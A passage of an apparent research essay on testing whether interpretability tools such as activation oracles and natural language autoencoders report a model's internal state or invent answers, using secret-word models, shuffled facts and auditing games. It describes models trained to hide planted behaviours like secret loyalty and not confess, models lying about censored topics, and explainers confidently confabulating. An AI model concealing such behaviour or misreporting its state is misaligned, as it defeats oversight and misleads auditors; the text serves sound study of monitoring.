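| Trial | Target's word | Explainer's word | A reporter answers | An author answers | A mixture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | moon | moon | moon | moon | moon |
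| Mismatched | moon | leaf | moon | leaf | sometimes moon, sometimes leaf |
| Blank | none | leaf | no word | leaf | sometimes no word, sometimes leaf |

Matched trials can't distinguish explainers that report from those that invent but, as in facilitated communication, they show whether an explainer can do the task at all. Blank trials show how readily an explainer invents an answer when there is nothing to find, provided it is allowed to say that there is nothing.

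Giving the secret-keeping model an unrelated prompt may not be enough for a blank trial, because the activations can still carry information about the secret. When Bersia and Gaintseva tried this, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations which word a model was hiding. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have recognised the individual models and not the words. Still, an explainer that names the word on such a trial could be reporting what is in the activations. The original model, before anyone trained a secret into it, makes a safer blank.

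### A worked example

A researcher runs 200 mismatched trials with ten possible words. The explainer gives the target's word 30 times, its own planted word 130 times, and some other word 40 times.

Those 40 answers match neither source, so they count as guesses. If guesses spread evenly over the ten words, eight in ten will match neither the target's word nor the explainer's. The 40 answers therefore imply 50 guesses in total, including five that match the target's word by chance and five that match the explainer's. Subtracting these chance matches leaves 25 reported answers and 125 authored ones. The shares are 12.5 percent reporting, 62.5 percent authoring and 25 percent guessing.

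On matched trials, the same explainer would be right whenever it reported or authored, and on a tenth of its guesses, for a score of 12.5 + 62.5 + 2.5 = 77.5 percent. Anyone who ran only matched trials would think the explainer was fairly good, even though only about one in six of its correct answers came from the target.

Explainers favor some words when they guess. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on models that researchers had each fine-tuned on a particular word. For one family of models, the descriptions mentioned "book" in 40 percent of the cases where the word was something else. This habit helped explain why the method seemed to do well on the model whose word was "book". The researchers found it by checking every description against every word. The ten-word test can correct for this habit by using every pairing of different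 target and explainer words equally often. An explainer that says "book" whenever it guesses will then match the target's word one time in ten on average, as it would if it guessed evenly.

### Why beating chance is too weak a pass mark

The 30 matches are 15 percent of the trials, but another 200 trials would give a somewhat different number. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for the margin of error gives margins that are too narrow on small tests of language models, and a margin of zero when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which avoids these problems, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 30 out of 200, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 10.7 to 20.6 percent.

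Random guessing among ten words would match the target 10 percent of the time. The whole interval lies above 10 percent, so the explainer beats chance, even though it invents five answers for every one it reports.

Running more trials makes this pass mark even weaker. An explainer that reported just over 1 percent of the time and otherwise guessed would match the target on about 11 percent of trials. After 10,000 trials the interval would run from about 10.4 to 11.6 percent, so this nearly useless explainer would pass too.

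Ten percent is also the wrong comparison for an explainer that mostly authors. Suppose it authors 90 percent of its answers, reports 5 percent and guesses the rest. It matches the target on only 5.5 percent of trials, which is well below chance, but nearly all of those matches are reports. In the worked example, luck accounts for about five matches, not 20, so the 30 observed are strong evidence that the explainer reports some of the time. If the target's word is equally likely to be any of the nine that the explainer doesn't hold, I(R;T|S) in that example is about 0.16 bits, out of a possible 3.17. This is above zero, as the definition requires, but someone who relied on these answers would usually be misled.

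The pass mark should therefore apply to the share of reporting. Here that share is 12.5 percent, with a range of roughly 7 to 18 percent given uncertainty about the number of guesses. The right mark depends on the use, and it can be lower for an auditor who checks every lead by other means than for a monitor that shuts a model down.

These margins assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 200 trials consist of 20 questions about each of ten targets, and answers about the same target tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.2. Under the standard correction, the trials are equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the interval for the 15 percent figure widens to roughly 7 to 29 percent, which includes chance. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook formula is unreliable for small clustered tests even when corrected, and recommend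 Bayesian methods for such tests. Using more targets with different secrets also helps, since further questions about the same ten add little.

### How information leaks, and how to stop it

A test of authorship fails if the explainer can learn the target's content from a source the researcher overlooked, such as the question itself. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), researchers gave an oracle activations from 16 runs in which a model's answer was "walk", and varied only the question. "What answer is this model going to give?" produced 2 correct answers, "What is the model recommending?" produced 7, and "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" produced 11. The researchers suspect that the oracle's training had prepared it to choose between two options but not to make open predictions. If so, the last question let the oracle report what it could already read from the activations. But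 guessing at random between "walk" and "drive" would give 11 or more correct answers about one time in ten, and an oracle that tended to say "walk" would do even better.

The control uses the same wording on trials where the right answer differs. The order of the options needs to vary too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation or deployment", and then asking again with the two words swapped, to cancel any preference for the second option. Both versions of the question still suggest that the model has a belief on the matter, and only a blank trial can test for the effect of that suggestion.

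A fixed habit can also hide real reporting. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle was right half the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers then measured how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", whatever its final answer. In random pairs of one flattering case and one honest case, it leaned further towards "Yes" on the flattering one 83 percent of the time, so its leaning did carry information about the target.

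Names and topics can also suggest answers. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes of invented people so that the attributes no longer fitted the people's names, accuracy fell sharply. Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal states. The labels came from a classifier that separated descriptions of ethical and unethical acts, so a model could predict them from the meaning of the sentences. Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new labels still described the model's internal state but no longer matched any obvious meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the score for always giving the most common label. This shows that the earlier success didn't require access to internal states. It is weaker evidence that the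 models have no such access, because an arbitrary pattern may be harder to report than a meaningful one.

Shared training data is a broader problem, because an explainer may predict the target's mistakes simply by making the same ones. Using an explainer from another company doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, random errors would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, especially if they came from the same developer or were both highly accurate, and two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data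 as one cause. The control is to give the target something the explainer could not have learned, such as a randomly chosen fact trained into the target alone. Li and colleagues also suggest using questions that the two models answer differently, and checking whether the explainer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations.

The person or model that scores the accounts can also leak the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. A judge who knows the secret is "moon" may read it into an account of "something distant and bright". To prevent this, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge only what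 it needs. To measure how informative an explanation is, a judge sees the explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the text the target read.

They also repeat the question with an explanation of a closely related text that has a different answer. One text might say "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other "Bob lent Alice a book". If the question is who lent the book, an explanation that mentions only that a book was lent helps equally in both cases and scores zero. The score rises only if the right explanation makes the judge more confident in the right answer than the wrong explanation does.

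Lenient scoring, such as accepting a right answer from any layer in Patchscopes, has a similar effect to a lenient judge. A model with 32 layers gives 32 outputs, and if each were an independent guess among ten words, at least one would be right about 97 percent of the time. The real inflation is smaller because the outputs resemble each other. A fair comparison must still give the author the same number of attempts.

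Some cues are hard to separate from what is being tested. Researchers have added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether anyone had interfered with them, so the model is both explainer and target. Singh and colleagues point out that if every trial is either normal or altered, a model that detects only that something is odd will look like one that detects interference. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards the concept but the activations were left unaltered. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as interference too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish interference from the effect of the prompt.

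### Where the analogy fails

An explainer and its target can be copies of one model, whereas a facilitator and a disabled person have separate memories. Withholding the target's activations from the explainer may therefore remove very little information. Bauer and colleagues trained a copy that received all the text the target had read up to that point, but no activations. Since it was the same model, it could in principle compute the same activations. In one early run it performed about as well as the oracle, although the researchers don't consider that result strong evidence. Such a copy would be authoring under the definition, because altering the target's state would not change what the copy said. It could still be accurate as long as the two models remained alike. Bauer and colleagues note that if copies matched oracles on every task, oracles would still help to show whether a particular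 activation contains something, or to audit a different model, but would be no better for monitoring.

An explainer can also do worse when the models it trained on resemble its target. Bersia and Gaintseva tested oracles on targets that were trained only on the secret-word game and were willing to give hints. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on targets with a different secret and 35 percent for oracles trained on targets with the same secret. When an oracle failed to say the word, the word was still detectable inside it. Presumably the oracle had learned to ignore something that was present throughout its training. So a failure on mismatched trials doesn't show that the target's state lacks the information, or even that the information never reached the explainer.

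In facilitated communication, the researcher knew the person had seen a cup, but nobody has a list of what is in a language model's activations. Researchers get around this by planting a secret, but the test then covers only planted secrets, which may be easier or harder to detect than a belief or plan that arose in ordinary training. Bersia and Gaintseva say their secret-keeping models don't represent every kind of hidden information.

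A researcher can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, by swapping one activation for another and seeing whether the account changes. But an account can change with the target and still be wrong. An explainer that output "leaf" whenever the target's word was "moon", and "moon" whenever it was "leaf", would get the highest possible score on I(R;T|S) and be wrong every time. An account must depend on the target to count as a report, but checking whether it is faithful still requires some independent knowledge of what the target holds.

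In other respects an AI explainer is much easier to test than a person. It doesn't get tired or nervous, and it won't remember the last trial unless the researcher lets it. The researcher can therefore repeat a trial with only the target's state changed, which is impossible with a person. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle, whereas the Finnish study of facilitated communication had 290 trials in all.

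An AI explainer can also be allowed to answer "I cannot tell", which requires a rule for when it should. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested four oracles and found that none gave a useful signal when asked to state its confidence as a number. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. When the possible answers were known in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still. Bauer and colleagues also used agreement on the secret-word task, where an oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. Keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed left 19.4 percent of the items, and 94.3 percent of those answers were right.

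Agreement between repeated answers shows that an answer is stable, but not where it came from. Checking for agreement works on the secret-word task because nothing in particular makes an oracle that can't read the word settle on another one. An explainer with a firm belief of its own could give the same authored answer ten times out of ten. If the explainer in the worked example said "I cannot tell" on all 50 trials where it would have guessed, it would give 150 answers, of which 25 would match the target. Its accuracy would rise only from 15 to about 17 percent. To be trustworthy, it would also have to withhold the 125 authored answers, and only mismatched trials can show whether it does.

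## Tests that take away the explainer's access to the target

A mismatched trial takes work to prepare because the target must contain information that the explainer lacks. An easier check is to repeat an ordinary test without the target's activations and compare the scores. The no-access baseline is the score that the explainer, or another model in its place, gets without those activations. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, outsiders who had never read the job applicant's file provided this kind of baseline.

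The same reasoning applies to AI explainers. If a model does just as well on a benchmark without the activations, a high score on that benchmark can't show that the explainer read them.

### Facts that both models already know

Li and colleagues applied this check to six sets of facts like the one about the United States and the dollar. For the baseline, they gave the text and the question in words to an ordinary copy of the target. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

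The table shows the share of correct answers when Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, was both target and verbalizer. The last column is from a follow-up experiment, described below.

| Facts about | Text alone | LIT | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and currencies | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Foods and countries | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
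| Athletes' positions | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athletes' sports | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Products and companies | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Stars and constellations | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, LIT tied with the baseline, and Patchscopes fell far below it despite having 32 chances at each question. With Ministral, a model of similar size from another company, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. When the team ran the Llama 3 jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the Patchscopes average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

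LIT did beat the baseline on both athlete tasks, by margins too large to put down to chance. Privileged information might explain this, but so might a simpler difference in answer length. LIT's training teaches the verbalizer to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may reach the 20-token limit before it gets past its preamble.

The LIT verbalizer must have used the activations to identify the country in the question, since it was never given the text. When the researchers trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama 3's activations, it scored zero on currencies, although Ministral got 85 percent of them right from the text. Apparently it couldn't identify the countries from the activations. The successful verbalizer probably gets the country from the activations and supplies the currency from its own knowledge.

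Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations hold enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model, called an inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct each text from the target's activations. They gave the reconstructed text to a model with no access to those activations and asked it the same questions.

When given the activations for every token, the inverter recovered the text almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how much two texts share the same word sequences. Its best score from a single activation was 13. With only one activation, it tended to keep the structure of a sentence but get the names wrong. For example, it changed a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

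Answers from the fully rebuilt text averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. The paper says that inversion always does better when both methods use only the target's fifteenth layer, but in its own figures LIT scores higher on the two athlete tasks. Answers from text rebuilt from one activation matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks and did much worse on others, such as constellations. Much of Patchscopes' advantage there came from its many attempts. With only one attempt, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and answers from the rebuilt text scored higher on nearly every task.

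The inversion experiment shows that a verbalizer could get its score by recovering the text and then answering as any reader would. But the inverter was a different model with different training, so verbalizers may not work this way.

### What a tie proves

If the explainer ties with the baseline, a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that it has privileged information. As on a matched trial, the explainer may have either reported its answers or invented them.

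Two methods that are each right 64 percent of the time may be right about different items. Comparing them item by item would show how often the activations changed the answer.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, works out what the activations could add in principle. A model computes its activations only from its weights and the text it is reading, so someone who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could recompute every activation from the text and would gain nothing by receiving them. The activations can still help someone who doesn't know the weights, because they carry traces of those weights, such as a habit the model picked up in fine-tuning. A benchmark for privileged information therefore needs questions whose answers depend on the target's weights.

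For questions that the text alone settles, such as whether a user asked about trademarks, there is a strict ceiling. Let A be the true answer, W the words the target has read, h the activation and R the explainer's account. If I(A;R) is the information that the account carries about the answer, then

I(A;R) ≤ I(A;h) ≤ I(A;W) = H(A)

The text fully determines the answers to these questions. The activation can't contain more information about an answer than the text does, and the explainer's account can't contain more than the activation. Even a perfect explainer could therefore only tie with a perfect reader of the text, so a tie isn't evidence against the explainer. Real readers are limited, though, and Denamganaï notes that an account could make a fact easier for them to use, even though it can't add information to the text.

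In practice, NLAs fall far short of this ceiling. For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations, Denamganaï had a language model write a short true account and eight false ones that changed one or two details. A judge then tried to pick out the true account. Its scores were scaled so that 0 is its score with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100 is perfect. The judge scored between 92 and 100 when it read the transcript. When it read an NLA's explanation instead, it scored 12 for one target model and about 25 for another.

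Other tests in the paper showed that the explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, so they seem to keep the topic but lose the details. The comparison put the NLA at a disadvantage because each explanation described one activation, while the transcript covered the whole conversation. A poor score also doesn't prove authoring, since an imprecise report would score badly too.

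### Text inversion in tests of oracles

Activation oracles are especially likely to recover text, because their training rewards it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, point out that about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples ask for the words before or after a given position. Suppose a model mentions modular arithmetic and then stops to reconsider. If the oracle says that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the doubt, or it may have recovered the last few words and guessed, a problem researchers call text inversion.

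Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, changed course in its written reasoning, and chose cases where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed every case that a language model could get right from the preceding text alone, without any activations, only about 5 percent were left.

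They also built pairs of problems in which one version left out a necessary fact. They inserted the same short phrases into the reasoning for both versions, so the words under examination were identical but the target's situation differed. When asked whether the target was missing information, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it still said something was 59 percent of the time. These answers look invented, or at best like reports of the words alone.

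Bauer and colleagues designed AObench, a set of tests meant to be harder to pass by text inversion. Its tasks include naming a secret word that the target avoids, predicting which answer the target would give if its reasoning were interrupted, and detecting when the target is about to revise a conclusion. They also trained the oracles on new questions. To write them, a language model split a stretch of the target's reasoning in two and asked a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Using these questions instead of the older set raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where zero is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.435.

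Whether an oracle beats the baseline can depend on how many activations it is given. Bauer and colleagues asked an older oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, and graded the answers out of 5. With only the last activation, the oracle averaged 1.26, below an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text. It matched that baseline with about the last 20 activations and beat it with 50, averaging 2.10.

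The oracle's win over the ordinary Qwen3-8B is also open to question, because only the oracle was trained to answer questions about a model's state. The fairer comparison is with the copy that Bauer and colleagues trained on the same task with text in place of activations. In their one early run, that copy did about as well as the oracle.

Small samples are another reason for caution. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible reasons for each change of course. It chose correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the words at that point. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

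Text inversion can't explain everything that verbalizers get right. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving identical text to three versions of one model, each with its own secret word. The NLA produced three different answers. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the targets.

### An oracle with nothing to read

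The most direct way to take away the explainer's access to the target is to run it without any activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this while studying Qwen3 models, which know about subjects that the Chinese government censors but often lie about them or refuse to discuss them. They used prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the explainer whether the target was hiding anything. They scored detection of the censorship out of three for each topic.

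The oracle scored 1, 2 and 2 with activations and 2, 3 and 2 without them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the transcript scored 2, 1 and 2.

The oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already knew the censored facts. The researchers suspect that training it to answer questions about hidden information also made it less reluctant to discuss them. Three prompts are far too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse. But its answers without activations must have come from the oracle itself, and they were at least as good as its answers with them. The correct answers it gave with activations are therefore no evidence that it was reading the target, though some of them may have come from doing so.

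### Predicting what an edit to the prompt would do

A better benchmark would ask about something that the transcript doesn't settle but researchers can still check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ask how a model would have behaved with a different prompt. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and runs experiments to see what causes it.

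CHIVE collects 30 responses from the target to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows it. It then edits the prompt several ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

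When Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program that contained a random-number function, it misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested that they were the limits of the range. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims, each stating that an edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything between. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing. A model that wasn't shown the results wrote the descriptions of the edits, so the wording couldn't reveal the results. The researchers also removed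 claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't repeat.

A baseline predictor then read only the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few active features, each with a short label. No predictor could run the edited prompt or alter the target's activations, since that would amount to doing the experiment.

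The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
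| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help Opus 4.8 on a second target, Qwen3-8B, either. To see whether a different setup would help, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of activations per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings. On short transcripts, they supplied the NLA's description of every token at once. None of these changes improved the results.

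The tools influenced the predictors. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 reversed its verdict on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, and more than four in five of these reversals were to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Results in individual cases were mixed. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a snippet of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The NLA's descriptions contained that stock phrase but nothing specific to the surrounding program. The predictor inferred that Gemma was repeating a memorised association, and correctly predicted that it would make the same mistake if it saw the snippet alone.

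In another case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user hadn't mentioned it, and the name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it eliminated the behaviour. Either Gemma represented the name as a famous streamer's and the NLA reported this, or the NLA recognised the name and added the fame itself. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the descriptions misled the predictor either way.

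The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely included an explicit statement that one caused the other. A judge found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. Checking the description of every token, not only those that the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

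One possible reason is that activations don't contain this kind of information, so researchers would have to trace the computation itself. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, lean towards this view because changes to NLAs that improved most of their scores did not improve their results on a test of whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Denamganaï's results suggest that activations do contain this information. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a hint had caused an answer, but the NLA's explanations conveyed little of this.

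The CHIVE result shows that these tools didn't help capable predictors with this task, but not that the tools invent what they report. An NLA could produce many true statements about an activation and still omit the one the predictor needs. It is also unknown how much the predictions could have improved, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. The predictors were also very good at reading transcripts, and weaker ones might have gained more from the tools.

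Karvonen and colleagues also applied a no-access baseline to the case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in support of NLAs. They described each odd behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training ended before the NLA paper came out, for their five best guesses at the cause. For the model that answered English prompts in Russian, Opus 4.1 named the badly translated training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. For the model that ignored the rigged calculator, both put the reported cause first every time.

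So the NLA wasn't needed to come up with these explanations. It may still have helped the auditors choose among them, which a list of guesses can't do. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers and could have unintentionally made the guessing easier.

### Why the same tools help in auditing games

Oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders have all done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and an auditor tries to discover it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models covering 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses.

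The benefit of reading or altering the target's activations depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In models that had learned it from invented documents describing it, tools that did this raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, and activation oracles were among the best of them. In models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with either kind. The most successful tool overall used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which required no access to activations. The agent succeeded 58 percent of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5 percent when it could only chat with the target.

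Karvonen and colleagues explain the contrast by what an auditor has to notice. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept active in the model that is unrelated to the conversation. An auditor can find a model's secret word by searching the activations where its reply begins for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause, such as the names "max" and "min", is already in the prompt. A tool that only mentions those names doesn't help the predictor, because the predictor needs to know how they are connected to the error.

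This explanation fits the rarity of causal statements, and it means that success in one setting is weak evidence of success in the other. In the auditing games, the planted concept is a change to the weights that the prompt doesn't reveal, so a text-only reader lacks information that the weights contain. The games are therefore better evidence that a tool can read a target's state, but worse evidence that it can explain why an ordinary model did something strange.

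### When descriptions beat the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model uses but doesn't put into words. Inferring who wrote a text helps a model predict the next word, but chatbot training may never teach it to state what it inferred. They used blog posts by people in three age groups, book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by native speakers of nine languages. They removed any text that revealed the age group, period or native language.

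Qwen3-8B then guessed the author's age group, the period or the native language, with 32 different wordings of the instructions. It read either the text itself or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, so one badly phrased question is unlikely to explain why it did worse with the text.

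This clearly beats a no-access baseline and shows that the descriptions gave Qwen3-8B information it couldn't extract from the text alone. The source of that information is less clear. With the text alone, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so the writing already contained evidence about the authors that a more capable reader could use.

Qwen3-8B may have inferred a writer's native language internally without stating it, in which case the NLA was reporting that inference. But the NLA may instead have recovered the writing style from the activations and inferred the language itself, like the explainer that decides a user is Irish. Its training could have made it better at such inferences than an ordinary chatbot, because it began by imitating a stronger Claude model's descriptions of whatever in a text was most useful for predicting the next word. A control would be to train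 a copy of Qwen3-8B to describe texts in the same way, but give it the words instead of the activations. If its descriptions helped as much, the activations would not be the source of the NLA's advantage.

Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the test suits models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability, and that stronger models need questions about things they can't already state. An auditor of Qwen3-8B could skip the NLA and have Opus 4.8 read the text, but an auditor of the strongest model available has no stronger model to use.

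## Tests that give the explainer and the target different knowledge

Withholding the activations shows whether an explainer needs them to score well. But if the explainer and the target have learned the same facts, this test doesn't show which model's knowledge an answer came from. Testers of facilitated communication solved a similar problem by showing the facilitator and the person being helped different pictures, such as a cup and a bus. With language models, researchers train a fact into either the explainer or the target, keep it out of the other, and check which model's version the explainer gives.

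### Invented people with likely and unlikely tastes

For a test they call PersonaQA, Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these roughly 36,000 texts. The verbalizer never saw them. The target then read "My name is", followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer used the target's activations to complete a phrase such as "The favorite food of".

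The facts come in three versions. In the first, they fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. In the second, they are shuffled among the people, so Aziz might come from France, eat Argentine barbecue and like skiing. In the third, both the names and the facts are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays a sport called zephyrball.

The shuffled version works much like the cup and the bus. The target has learned that Aziz comes from France. The verbalizer was given no information about Aziz, but a model trained on a lot of text will associate the name with Pakistan. The table shows how often LIT gave each kind of answer when Llama 3 was both target and verbalizer.

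| Attribute | Likely facts: correct answer | Shuffled facts: what the target had learned | Shuffled facts: the likely answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

LIT named the country the target had learned only 3 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time it named the country that suited the person's name. The verbalizer never received the name as text, so it must have recovered the name from the activations and then added a country of its own. A preference for popular answers can't explain the gap, because shuffling moves answers between people without making any answer rarer.

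LIT gave the likely answers about as often when the target had learned different answers as when it had learned the likely ones. For countries, it gave them more often when the target had learned different answers, 94 percent of the time versus 72 percent. The design doesn't explain that difference, but evidently the verbalizer could answer "Pakistan" for Aziz even when the target didn't associate the two.

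The first version also shows a weakness in no-access baselines. A model given the name as text, without activations, got 36 percent of the likely countries right, half of LIT's score. With Ministral, the text-only model scored 3 percent and LIT scored 100 percent. The shuffled version shows that LIT mostly wasn't drawing on the target's knowledge, though these gaps alone would suggest that it was. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to LIT's shorter answers and the text-only model's refusals.

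Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, getting 24 percent of sports and 27 percent of board games right. Li and colleagues suspected that this was because it had many scored outputs for each question. To check, they asked an ordinary Llama 3 each question the same number of times, without any activations, and counted a success if any answer was right. It scored 19 percent on both. Repeated guessing could therefore produce most of Patchscopes' score.

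On the fantasy facts, both methods scored zero for every attribute. Ministral did too, apart from one accidental match inside a longer word. Yet the Llama 3 target had learned much of this material. When given an opening such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it continued correctly 50 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the attribute.

I think the shuffled facts are better evidence of authoring than the zeros. A zero shows that the verbalizer didn't convey the target's facts, but not where its own answers came from. The verbalizer might also have scored zero because it couldn't spell out words it had never seen, like "zephyrball", even if it could detect something about the sport. The shuffled answers were ordinary words, and the wrong ones had an identifiable source.

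In both versions, the target model might know that the person comes from France without that fact being active while it reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer invented "Pakistan" either way. But if the fact wasn't active, the verbalizer had no country to report, and its failure would be weak evidence about whether it can read a fact that is present.

### When only the verbalizer knew the facts

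Li and colleagues next gave the verbalizer some knowledge of the fantasy people. They enlarged the set to 200 people and gave each attribute at most ten possible answers. They trained the verbalizer on 160 of these people before its LIT training, and trained the target on all 200. They then tested the pair on the 40 people that only the target had been trained on.

They then reversed the usual arrangement by taking the activations from a Llama 3 that had never learned the fantasy facts, so only the verbalizer had learned them. Its answers still had accuracies from 0.12 to 0.50.

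| Attribute | LIT, target knew the facts | LIT, target did not | Patchscopes, target knew the facts | Patchscopes, target did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
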